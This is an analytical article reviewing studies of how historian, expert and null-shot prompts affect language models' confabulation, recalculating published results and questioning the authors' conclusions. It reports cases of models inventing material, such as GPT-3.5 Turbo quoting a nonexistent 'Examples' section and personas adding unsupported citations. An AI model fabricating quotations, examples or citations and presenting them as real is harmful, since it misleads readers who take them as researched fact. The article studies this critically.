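GPT-5-chat did best overall, reaching the study's highest score, 59.7%, with the discussion prompt and the event-type hint. With the plain prompt and the same hint, it scored 55.5%. Every added prompt except the order to give a false answer improved its score at least slightly, both with and without the hint.

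The historian prompt had the most erratic effects. It raised OLMo-2-7B from 33.8% to 49.1% and lowered OLMo-2-32B from 44.9% to 37.3%. With the hint, the changes were larger: the 7B model rose from 38.5% to 58.8% and the 32B model fell from 48.4% to 34.3%. In both cases, the larger model led with the plain prompt but fell behind the smaller one with the persona. Qwen3-4B gained 10.4 points without the hint, while a version of the same model labelled 0725 lost 6.4 points.

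These swings are too large to be sampling error, but their cause is unclear. Sui and colleagues checked by hand that nearly all the other replies were readable and followed the instructions, so OLMo-2-7B probably didn't gain 15 points from a parsing problem. A change in its writing style could still have brought its replies closer to o3's summaries without improving its guesses. A person would have to compare the replies from both prompts to find out.

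### Do the prompts reliably help?

Sui and colleagues conclude that prompts that explicitly steer models towards hallucination "reliably improve confabulation performance". The averages calculated from the published scores, with each model weighted equally, give little support to this conclusion.

| Prompt | Mean without hint | Models above plain | Mean with hint | Models above plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
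| Plain | 40.4 | n/a | 44.5 | n/a |
| Confabulation | 40.7 | 10 of 18 | 43.8 | 9 of 18 |
| Null-shot | 42.0 | 14 of 18 | 45.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Discussion | 41.8 | 12 of 18 | 42.5 | 7 of 18 |
| Clever | 40.1 | 10 of 18 | 44.1 | 9 of 18 |
| False answer | 24.1 | 0 of 18 | 28.0 | 0 of 18 |
| Historian, without Gemma 2 | 41.0 (plain: 40.5) | 8 of 16 | 41.9 (plain: 44.8) | 4 of 16 |

The confabulation prompt and the order to give a false answer are the most open requests for hallucination. Without the hint, the confabulation prompt changed the average by 0.3 points, while the order to give a false answer cut it by 16. The historian prompt helped 8 of the 16 models with usable output, but with the hint it made most of them worse. The discussion prompt's advantage also disappeared with the hint.

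The claim looks better if one picks the best prompt for each model, but that improvement could be due to chance. Without the hint, 17 of the 18 models beat their plain score with at least one added prompt. Suppose each of the five added prompts other than the order to give a false answer were as likely to help as to hurt. A model would then improve with at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so about 17 of 18 models would improve even if no prompt had any real advantage.

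The evidence of a benefit is strongest for the null-shot cue. It beat the plain prompt in 14 of 18 models both with and without the hint, though its average lead fell from 1.6 points to 0.7. If each model's result were an independent coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The results aren't independent, since many of the models belong to the same families and all of them answered the same questions, but a small benefit is still the most likely explanation.

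Sui and colleagues call the behaviour volatile and sensitive to the prompt, but they find that the prompts rank moderately similarly across models, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.403, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some of that agreement must come from the prompt that orders a false answer, because every model did worse with it.

The comparison may also be biased in the opposite direction, toward the plain prompt. That prompt went through several rounds of refinement before the experiment, while the added prompts stayed as close as possible to their original wording. A historian prompt refined in the same way might have done better.

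The event-type hint helped more than any framing did, raising the plain prompt's average by 4.1 points. The type of event made an even larger difference. Averaged over all models and prompts, 44.8% of replies about jobs and positions counted as correct, compared with 24.9% of those about beliefs and opinions. An organist's next post is fairly easy to guess from the rest of her timeline, but the other events often give no sign that she changed her mind about something.

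### What else the prompts changed

Unlike most null-shot cues, the line in this study names a real document by title, collection and year. The prompt omits the document's text, but the title may still be informative. If the line for the Memphis organist named a book of interviews with gospel musicians, a musical event would be a reasonable guess, whether or not the model behaved as though it had read the book. If the model had seen the document in training, the title might also help it reproduce part of the contents.

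The null-shot advantage shrank when models received the hint, which fits this explanation because a title and an event type could supply some of the same information. This is weak evidence, though, because most of the other prompts, which carried no titles, also did worse relative to the plain prompt when the hint was given. A better control would add the title, collection and year to the plain prompt without telling the model to consult anything. Any remaining difference would then be due to the cue.

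The two historian prompts have a similar problem because both combine a role with permission to invent, and the study tested neither alone. The swings in OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-32B might come from the role, the permission, or some other feature of the wording.

The main experiment used deterministic decoding, so it has only one reply per question. Sui and colleagues also ran an ablation that varied the temperature for ten of the models. Its scores correspond to the runs with the event-type hint. This ablation tests whether the results depend on deterministic decoding, but it doesn't change the wording of the prompts, so it can't separate the effect of a historian's role from the effect of permission to invent.

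### Closeness is not an invention rate

The score measures how close a guess comes to the truth, not how often a model guesses. Suppose again that the organist founded a youth choir at her church in 1938, and that a model gives one of these replies.

| Reply | Likely score | Invented? |
|---|---|---|
| She started a children's choir at her church. | Correct | Yes |
| She left Memphis to train as a nurse. | Wrong | Yes |
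| The timeline does not say what happened in 1938. | Wrong | No |

The model has no evidence for the choir beyond its fit with the other events, so the first reply is as much an invention as the second, though a good one. Because the plain prompt requires an event and rules out commentary, the invention rate would be close to 100% in almost every column, which leaves no room for a persona or a null-shot cue to raise it.

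The third reply is the honest one, but it scores as badly as the nurse. Something similar happened in the experiment when Phi-4 was told to write something false: it often refused to answer, and its score fell from 44.2% to 4.9%. On this measure, a framing that made a model more cautious would look harmful.

The false-answer prompt therefore scored low mostly because the models wrote events that were further from the truth, as instructed, not because they invented less. How closely they followed the instruction varied a lot. Qwen3-4B-0725's score fell from 47.1% to 11.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 35.8% to 34.2%.

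Even so, 24.1% of the replies to this prompt counted as correct. Some models probably ignored the instruction, and others may have given wrong answers that were close enough to the truth to pass the threshold. It would help to know how often an event from an unrelated person's timeline passes. If that happened 15% or 20% of the time, a plain score of 40% would be much less impressive.

Closeness is a reasonable measure for scholars who want plausible candidates to check against an archive. Testing whether framing makes models invent more would require changing the plain prompt to accept "unknown" as an answer, then counting how often each framing still led the models to supply an event.

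## Historian, futurist and expert personas

A persona prompt can give the model a voice, describe it as an expert or permit it to invent. Many prompts, including the historian prompts that Sui and colleagues tested, do more than one of these. Each would affect the model's responses differently when it is free to decline a question.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Expected effect on wrong answers | Expected effect on abstentions |
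|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Write like a Victorian naturalist." | Little, unless replies get longer | Little |
| Expertise | "You are a distinguished historian." | Fewer if the role brings out knowledge, more if it discourages admitting ignorance | Fewer inside the field, more outside it |
| Permission to invent | "If the record is silent, make a plausible guess." | More | Fewer |

The effect of an expert persona is the hardest to predict. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested expert roles in their guidance for developers, according to the Wharton School report *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). The usual reasoning is that text by experts is more often right, so a prompt that implies an expert author should make right answers more likely. But experts rarely publish on questions they can't answer, so the same prompt might also make "I don't know" less likely,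 unless the role calls for caution.

A prompt can permit invention without giving the model an expert persona. In *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), a role-playing game set in Vienna in June 1936, the model plays the people whom a time traveller meets while investigating the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick. The prompt specifies a "sober and factual" tone and instructs the model to keep to the historical facts, but then adds, "If you must extrapolate events, always stick to historical plausibility." If this prompt produced more invented events than a plain question, the permission to extrapolate would be a more likely cause than the tone.

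### Where the historian and futurist prompts came from

Neither of the two earlier papers behind the historian prompts in *Critical Confabulation* tested a historian or counted invented content.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) gave three open models up to 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They counted an answer as correct only if the number matched exactly. They compared 60 system messages with a baseline of no system message, building each one from an opener, a task description and a closer such as "This will be fun!" Two openers were personas, an expert mathematician and a professor of mathematics.

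The best message for the largest model, Llama2-70B, opened with the professor persona. Reasoning step by step, the model solved 70% of 100 problems with this message and 63% with no message. It scored 67% with the same message minus the professor, so most of the gain came from the rest of the message. Across all 12 combinations of task description and closer, the published scores averaged 66.1% with no opener, 66.3% with the mathematician and 67.0% with the professor, so the professor added about one correct answer per 100 problems.

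Battle and Gollapudi then had each model write and refine its own prompts. Llama2-70B wrote one that requests help plotting a course through turbulence and starts the answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". The prompt got 66% on the 50 problems used to tune it but only 52% on the 50 evaluation problems, where the model had scored 60% with no system message. That drop is only four problems and could be chance, but the evaluation scores don't support Battle and Gollapudi's suggestion that an affinity for Star Trek can improve a model's mathematical reasoning.

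The other, *LLM Discussion*, was about creativity. It put four copies of GPT-3.5 into a five-round discussion, gave each a role such as Futurist or Environmentalist, and told them to be as creative as they could. The tasks, taken from creativity tests for people, included thinking of uses for a fork, listing similarities between a book and a magazine, and improving a bicycle. The main baseline was a single copy that received only the task.

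ChatGPT rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.47 to 4.44 for uses of objects, and by 0.63 to 1.19 points on the other three tests. Human raters also found the discussion's ideas more original than the single copy's on all four tests. These gains combine the effects of the roles, the discussion and the request for creativity, so they don't isolate the effect of the personas.

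The paper also tested 16 roles one at a time, without a discussion. The Futurist scored highest for originality, at 3.86, and the Social Entrepreneur lowest, at 3.43. The results table doesn't name the test, but the numbers of ideas suggest it was the one about uses of objects. If so, the Futurist scored about 0.4 points higher than the single copy's 3.47, and some other roles added almost nothing.

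A model can score high on originality without saying anything false. The Futurist's proposal to add virtual reality to an umbrella makes no claim about existing umbrellas. But when a question has factual answers, creativity ratings can reward invention. Asked for one way in which a donkey and a horse are alike, a model replied that both might accompany people on journeys through space. ChatGPT gave this 1 out of 5 for elaboration, which measures how well an answer develops its idea. Ten people gave it an average of 3.88.

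### Expert personas on multiple-choice questions

Most large tests of expert personas use multiple-choice questions, which can't directly show whether a model invents answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it gets about 10 of the other 40 right by luck and scores about 70%, with or without a historian persona. Without options, the same model might decline all 40 under a plain prompt and invent answers to all 40 as a historian, a difference the multiple-choice score would miss.

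These tests show whether a persona helps a model draw on what it learned in training. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles, including mother, lawyer and AI assistant, on 2,410 questions from the MMLU exam. The current version of the paper covers nine open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Compared with asking the question alone, no role significantly improved accuracy, most made no significant difference, and some lowered it.

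Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers. But their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random, as one would expect if roles mostly change answers unpredictably.

They also tried telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"), which worked slightly better than telling it who it was. Descriptions of the user can have much larger effects. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), adding a user persona unrelated to the question reduced models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by up to 55% of its baseline. Because that persona describes the user, the result is weak evidence of what happens when the model itself plays an expert.

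Basil and colleagues used harder questions and repeated each one 25 times per prompt. They gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. The standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so their baseline wasn't entirely plain.

On GPQA, no expert persona significantly improved any model. The only significant gain came from the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 percentage points. With so many combinations of model and persona, this odd result may well be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five experts, including by 8.9 points with the engineer. The personas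 also included a world-class expert in history, but none of the questions were about history.

The finding most relevant to confabulation is that an expert role from the wrong field can sharply raise abstentions. Given such a role, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42%, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. Questions that always list the right answer make it hard to test whether the model abstains less often inside its assigned field.

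Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including 381 history questions. Some personas, such as an expert in history, matched the whole task, while others, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, were written for a single question. The baseline was the same question with no persona.

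Depending on the model and type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving significantly in 37% of tasks and getting worse in none with moderately specialized experts. More specialized personas don't guarantee better answers, though. With very specialized experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse in 22% of tasks and improved in half as many.

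Irrelevant details had larger effects. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The measure takes the lowest score among several such personas, so it would tend to show a drop even if the details only changed the answers slightly and at random, but a drop of almost 30 points is far too large to explain this way. Some of it may be parsing failures, because a program extracted the answers by looking for fixed patterns of text.

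### What personas change in open-ended answers

A model answering an open-ended question can abstain, hedge or add claims that nobody asked for. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 such questions to GPT-4o mini. Some asked for advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, and others asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

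The baseline was a neutral system instruction, and a second prompt added a general expert role. Two more prompts used a detailed role from a library of 38, selected either by text similarity alone or with another model making the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
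| Neutral | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Role chosen with a model's help | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, and left accuracy about the same. The largest gain in depth was about half a standard deviation. Overall, the roles chosen with a model's help scored slightly higher than the baseline on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for explanation (4.32 against 4.44). They also scored higher than the baseline in medicine and psychology, but lower in finance, law, science and technology.

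The accuracy rating is only weak evidence of how much the models invented. Both kinds of detailed role made answers substantially longer, and a longer answer can contain more false claims without getting a lower rating. The judge also had no source to check the answers against, and Xiao and colleagues didn't count abstentions.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether personas increase invention. The researchers collected real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and then a task, and rewrote each one in two versions that differed only in the role. In one example, a cardiologist persona is asked to write a short emergency-department guideline on heart failure. The researchers removed tasks that depended on the role, which made the comparison cleaner but probably excluded most requests to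 speak as a historical figure. A model playing the user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

To measure fabrication, a model judge used the same checklist on both versions to look for specific details that nothing in the conversation supported, such as citations, statistics, quotations, and named people or organizations. The table shows how much each score changed with the persona, in percentage points of the scale. A negative number in the first column means the version with the persona had more unsupported detail.

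| Model | Non-fabrication | Expert depth | Domain correctness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −2.45 | +19.81 | +6.13 | −24.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.60 | +18.45 | +6.63 | −26.95 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.05 | +19.61 | +8.04 | −27.06 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | −0.67 | +19.27 | +9.07 | −28.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.91 | +7.70 | +4.53 | −20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.95 | −0.22 | −4.61 | −16.97 |
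| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.59 | +10.54 | +1.58 | −29.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.84 | +1.02 | +0.46 | −30.14 |

Six of the eight models produced more unsupported detail with personas, but the average change was only 0.9 points. Ji and colleagues conclude that personas increase unsupported detail, although a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time if each model were equally likely to move in either direction. The individual changes may be more reliable than this suggests, since each is an average over many pairs of conversations, but they are small compared with the others in the table.

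Their measure also doesn't separate true details from false ones, because nobody checked them against sources. If a cardiologist persona led a model to cite a real study from memory, the citation would apparently count against the model just as an invented one would, so some of the small increase may be correct information. The measure may also miss false claims, since a judge with no access to sources can overlook one that sounds like common knowledge.

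Personas had a much larger effect on how well models followed instructions. Both versions of each task contained the same constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and a program checked whether the replies obeyed them. Every model did worse with a persona, by 17 to 30 points. This is a different failure from invention, but it might contribute to it. If a developer combines an expert role with "say so if you don't know", the persona could make the model less likely to follow that instruction too. Ji and colleagues tested only constraints on things like format, length, wording and language.

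On this evidence, an expert persona is reasonable when the aim is a professional tone, a more detailed document or cautious medical advice. Most of the models that Ji and colleagues tested showed large gains in depth, which remained after controlling for length. These gains may not hold for every model, however, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for correctness and for producing complete documents both fell by more than four points. For short factual questions, a role offers little benefit and risks a refusal or a less readable answer.

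### When a false statement is role-play

The personas Basil and colleagues tested included a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". A model playing this child should get physics questions wrong, but the accuracy score counts those answers as failures even though they fit the persona. Historical personas raise the same problem, because people in the past believed things that turned out to be false.

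*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested models on beliefs that their personas would have held. The personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin and Aristotle, and five generic characters from past eras. Darwin, for example, believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, so a model that plays him well should agree with this.

A reply in character can therefore be right or wrong in two ways, as these made-up examples show.

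| Statement in Darwin's voice | Correct today? | Faithful to Darwin? |
|---|---|---|
| "Light travels through the luminiferous aether." | No | Yes |
| "Parents pass on their traits through DNA." | Yes | No |
| "I first doubted that species were fixed over breakfast in Lima." | Invented | Invented |

The first statement is role-play and would mislead only a reader who wanted modern physics. The second is an anachronism. The third is a confabulation about Darwin's life. It would be harmless in a comic sketch, but a student might well quote it in an essay.

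Whether a statement misleads depends on what the reader knows and wants. A reader who knows that a model is playing a part can discount the character's opinions, but may still take names, dates and anecdotes as researched facts. Other readers may not know about the persona, either because it is in the system prompt, where developers usually put it and users don't normally see it, or because someone has copied the reply out of its conversation. A modern expert persona gives the reader even less reason for doubt. Someone who asks a "cardiologist" for a clinical guideline wants real references, so the role doesn't excuse invented ones.

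In *When Role-playing*, system prompts made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as its assigned persona every time, but its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) mostly separated true statements from false ones as before. This suggests that prompted role-play changes a model's output more than what it represents as true.

The researchers also wrote a persona's false belief into the conversation as the model's own statement, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama 3.3 70B defended the belief 14.2% of the time after light training on 300 in-character answers per persona, and 62.3% of the time after more intensive character training. Someone who questions a lightly trained character will therefore often see it back down, but can't count on this with a more intensively trained one. Because the test started from prepared claims, it doesn't measure how often a persona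 makes up false claims unprompted.

An answer in the voice of a famous person can be checked against that person's record. Many users instead ask for a typical voice, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", an example from *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past. A good answer has to be accurate, fit the writer's social position and match the style of the period. Casual readers notice style most easily, and a convincing style may make an inaccurate answer more believable. *Chronologic* is partly meant to assess this risk for people who ask a model what Victorians thought about a social problem. Because many different answers can be valid, it is difficult to say when one has become a caricature.

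The Vienna game mixes the two kinds of statement in a single reply. Players know that the conversation is imaginary, but the prompt also calls for real political events and doesn't instruct the model to separate fact from plausible extrapolation. A player could later remember an invented motive for Schlick's murder as history.

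## Null-shot prompts that point to missing examples

A null-shot cue gives a model false information about the prompt, rather than about the model itself as a persona prompt does. In *Null-Shot Prompting*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) tested a version meant to suit any task. It begins "Look at examples in the 'Examples' section" and tells the model to "utilize examples and information from that section" when doing the task. The task follows, but the prompt contains no examples.

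The researchers found the idea by accident in an earlier project, while using a language model to improve a prompt for sorting online comments into toxic and clean. The best resulting prompt included an instruction to use the information in a "Prediction result" section and to consider the other examples there. No such section existed, so the model doing the rewriting had apparently made it up. The researchers were surprised that the prompt still did so well and wrote a general version of the instruction. But the original prompt also required a written reason before the verdict, which might have helped on its own.

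### Four ways to respond

A model can respond to the cue in at least four ways, and the 2024 paper prints examples of each.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | After a passage about panic buying of salt in China, GPT-4 Turbo simply picks an option. |
| Object | Asked whether robes and pointy hats would be useful costumes for *Macbeth*, Claude 3 Opus says it has no "Examples" section and asks for the missing material. |
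| Treat other text as the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo says it will work out a student's class hours from the examples section, then uses the figures in the question. |
| Invent examples | Asked who UEFA named best player of Euro 2012, GPT-3.5 Turbo answers Andrés Iniesta and quotes a sentence saying so from the "Examples" section. |

A reply can also combine these. When asked whether one shotgun blast would kill all of a squid's brains, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it had no access to the section, but still reasoned about the question and answered it. This is arguably the best response, since the question doesn't depend on the examples.

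Inventing examples is the clearest case of confabulation, and an accuracy score can't detect it. Iniesta did win the award, so the reply counts as correct despite the made-up quotation. Claude 3 Haiku, asked to find an angle in a triangle, quoted an "example" that was the question itself with the answer of 47° filled in. It then applied "the same logic" to the problem and also got the right answer. The paper prints four replies with invented examples but doesn't report how common they were.

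### The 2024 results

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and early 2024 on eight sets of 254 to 3,498 questions, each with and without the phrase. Each model answered every question once per prompt, at temperature zero. A program extracted the answer from each reply and marked the reply wrong if it couldn't find one.

The main results are relative changes, meaning the difference between the two scores divided by the plain score. The table also shows the change in percentage points.

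| Model | Questions | Plain | Null-shot | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Chat) | AQuA (maths, five options) | 25.59% | 37.01% | +11.4 | +44.62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AQuA | 42.91% | 57.48% | +14.6 | +33.94% |
| PaLM 2 | WinoGrande (fill a gap, two options) | 72.69% | 80.03% | +7.3 | +10.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 67.01% | 72.3% | +5.3 | +7.89% |
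| Claude 3 Opus | TriviaQA (trivia, no options) | 85.2% | 20.7% | −64.5 | −75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | WinoGrande | 70.96% | 0.63% | −70.3 | −99.11% |
| Claude 2.1 | WinoGrande | 2.21% | 0.24% | −2.0 | −89.29% |

Gemini has the larger relative gain on AQuA, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more points. Claude 2.1's fall of 89% is close to Claude 3 Opus's 99% in relative terms, but it amounts to only 25 questions out of 1,267. Claude 2.1 scored only 2% even without the phrase. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the program must have found hardly any usable answers.

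Scores rose in 34 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 46. Twenty of the gains were statistically significant. The Google models and GPT-3.5 Turbo accounted for most of the gains, while GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude models mostly did worse, except in some cases on reading comprehension. The researchers found little benefit in models with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the effect emerges only in larger models, although their preprint, *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, had reported that the phrase worked on Llama 2 7B.

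### Large drops and objections

The largest losses may reflect models refusing to treat the missing examples as real, which would be the opposite of confabulation. An appendix reports how many replies contained a phrase telling the user that the examples were unavailable.

| Model | Questions | Drop in points | Replies with a counted objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | WinoGrande | 70.3 | 61.7% |
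| Claude 3 Opus | TriviaQA | 64.5 | 16.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 64.1 | 13.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | TriviaQA | 53.4 | 45.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | TriviaQA | 46.8 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | TriviaQA | 44.9 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | StrategyQA | 13.0 | 53.9% |

Each objection can account for at most one lost correct answer. The counted objections could therefore explain all of Gemini's drop on TriviaQA and most of Claude 3 Opus's drop on WinoGrande, but no more than 16 of the 64.5 points that Opus lost on TriviaQA. GPT-4 Turbo's responses to more than half of the StrategyQA questions contained objections, but its score fell only 13 points, probably because it often went on to answer, as it did in the squid example.

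The counts are probably too low, because a model can refuse without mentioning the examples. When asked whether Metallica's haircuts hurt their sales, Gemini 1.0 Pro replied that "the provided context" had no information about this and that it couldn't answer. A search for phrases about missing examples could easily miss that reply.

The scores are better evidence. Claude 3 Opus got 0.63% on WinoGrande and 4.93% on StrategyQA, which both have two options per question. If invented examples had confused it, it should still have been right about half the time, so nearly all of its replies must have contained no choice that the program could read. Some may have had an unusual format, but given the counted objections, most were probably refusals or requests for the missing section.

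This argument doesn't work for TriviaQA, where a guess is almost never right. The program accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, so formatting didn't cause Opus's failures. Opus knew 85% of the answers when asked plainly, so it seems more likely that it refused in words that weren't counted as objections than that it answered wrongly. The same may be true of Claude 3 Sonnet, but there is much less evidence, with only six counted objections in 1,000 replies. The researchers published the raw replies, so someone could settle the question by reading them.

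### Fewer blocked replies

PaLM 2 improved on seven of the eight question sets, apparently the strongest result for the phrase, but part of the gain may come from fewer blocked replies. Google's safety filters replaced many of the model's replies with empty text, which the program marked as wrong, and this happened less often when the phrase was added. The last two columns of the table give accuracy among unblocked replies, calculated from the published figures.

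| Questions | Blocked, plain | Blocked, null-shot | Accuracy if not blocked, plain | Accuracy if not blocked, null-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.9% | 3.3% | 71.1% | 68.6% |
| WinoGrande | 9.8% | 0.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 10.2% | 2.8% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| RACE-h | 15.2% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 83.6% |

PaLM 2 had some of its largest gains on these four sets, but they came from answering more often rather than from giving better answers. The calculation is approximate, since the blocked questions may have been easier or harder than the others, but it suggests that invented examples explain very little of the gains. According to the preprint, PaLM 2 also tended to answer multiple-choice questions with a single character, which is too short to include any examples.

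Blocked replies can't explain the gains in arithmetic. GPT-3.5 Turbo had none, and Gemini 1.0 Pro had too few to matter much.

### Is hallucination acting as creativity?

Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic gains occur because hallucination acts as a form of creativity. A maths problem can often be solved in many ways, so a model that invents more freely might find a better one. They argue similarly about geometry, which they think requires creativity more than reasoning.

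Their experiment doesn't test this. They didn't count invented examples, check whether the phrase led models to use more varied methods, or compare the phrase with a neutral sentence of the same length. Claude 3 Haiku's reply about the triangle gives the theory little support, because its invented example copied the problem and offered no new way to solve it.

A simpler explanation is that the phrase made models write out their working. The plain prompt ended with "Answer:", which may encourage a model to answer straight away. The preprint describes the method as a way to get models to write more before they reach a conclusion. If this explanation is right, asking a model to work step by step should help at least as much, and it did for these two models.

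| Model | Questions | Plain | Null-shot | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AQuA | 42.9% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 54.9% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Chat) | AQuA | 25.6% | 37.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Chat) | GSM8K | 52.4% | 67.0% | 70.9% |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo replies printed for these two sets do work through the calculations in steps. Comparing the length of replies with and without the phrase would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report it.

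PaLM 2 (Chat)'s results on MATH, a harder problem set, don't fit this pattern. Its algebra score rose from 3.5% to 12.3% with the null-shot phrase, but only to 4.2% with a request to work step by step. The phrase also beat the step-by-step request on the other six topics. The phrase may have helped the model follow the particular answer format these problems required, or it may have helped the model solve them, for reasons nobody has identified.

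The preprint also treats the gains as a measure of hallucination. It says that GPT-3.5 Turbo "exhibits strong hallucination" in arithmetic because its scores rose, and it proposes using the phrase to compare how much different models hallucinate. This reasoning is circular. It would also count PaLM 2 as hallucinating more because Google's filters blocked fewer of its replies. A model that invented an example for every question but gave the same final answers as it did without the phrase would appear not to hallucinate.

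### Changing the wording and position

The researchers tried three shorter versions of the phrase on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They say the full phrase has two parts, an instruction to look at the examples and an instruction to use them, and that the last version has neither.

| Version | AQuA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42.9% | 54.9% |
| Full phrase | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Only the instruction to use the examples | 58.7% | 64.1% |
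| Only the instruction to look at the examples | 47.2% | 59.8% |
| "Both removed" | 54.7% | 63.6% |

The last version kept most of the gain on AQuA (a relative change of +27.52%) and slightly more than the full gain on GSM8K. Its wording was "Perform the following task as demonstrated in the 'Examples' section," so, like the other two versions, it still referred to a section that doesn't exist. The comparison therefore shows that the exact verbs matter somewhat, but not whether the false reference matters. Testing that would have required a version with only "Perform the following task."

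The text also claims that this version did worse than the full phrase on everything except geometry, but the paper's tables show that it did better on GSM8K, precalculus, the easier reading comprehension set and ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

The paper's overview of these tests recommends putting the phrase at the end of the prompt, but its detailed discussion recommends the beginning. The results favour the beginning on all 15 sets and topics except GSM8K. Moving the phrase to the end lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on WinoGrande from 58.9% to 18.6%. This is again far below chance, so the position probably affected whether the model gave a readable answer.

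Comparing the phrase with real examples would also be useful. The preprint likens the missing examples to the real ones in few-shot prompting, but real examples don't always help either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help* (2026) tested five models with up to eight examples. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight, but Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, and its F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 when it was given two.

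### Detecting hallucinations and working step by step

The researchers expected the phrase to make models worse at spotting hallucinations in other text. They tested this with *HaluEval*, asking each model whether a given response contained a hallucination. Scores rose in 25 of 40 comparisons, 14 of them significantly. The test measures how well models judge a response, not how often they invent content themselves.

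Some of the gains mean little. The largest relative gain, 141.94%, was PaLM 2 (Chat)'s rise from 0.62% to 1.5% on summaries. The questions were yes-or-no, and about half of the summaries contained a hallucination, so always answering "yes" would have scored around 50%. A few gains are more credible, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's rise from 71.1% to 74.6% on dialogue.

Another experiment added "step-by-step" to the null-shot phrase and compared it with an ordinary request to work step by step. Scores fell in 61 of 80 comparisons on the main question sets but rose in 40 of 70 on MATH. The researchers take the losses as evidence that reasoning counteracts hallucination. But Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on WinoGrande fell from 62.8% to 0.2%, which again suggests refusals or unreadable replies. The model may well have been inventing less, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that reasoning was the cause.

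All of these results come from old models, and the effects of prompting techniques can change. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on coding tasks, though without a null-shot prompt. The advantage of giving real examples over none shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 1.3. A null-shot phrase that helped GPT-3.5 Turbo with arithmetic may not help a current model. Sui and colleagues tried an adapted null-shot line on newer models, but they measured closeness to a hidden event, so their results don't settle this.

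### Training with a request for examples

A follow-up by Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, moved the idea from prompting to training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. The researchers trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, with half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. The copies differed only in the opening prompt and matching format, which asked the model to begin by thinking, making a plan, writing code, recalling knowledge or listing examples.

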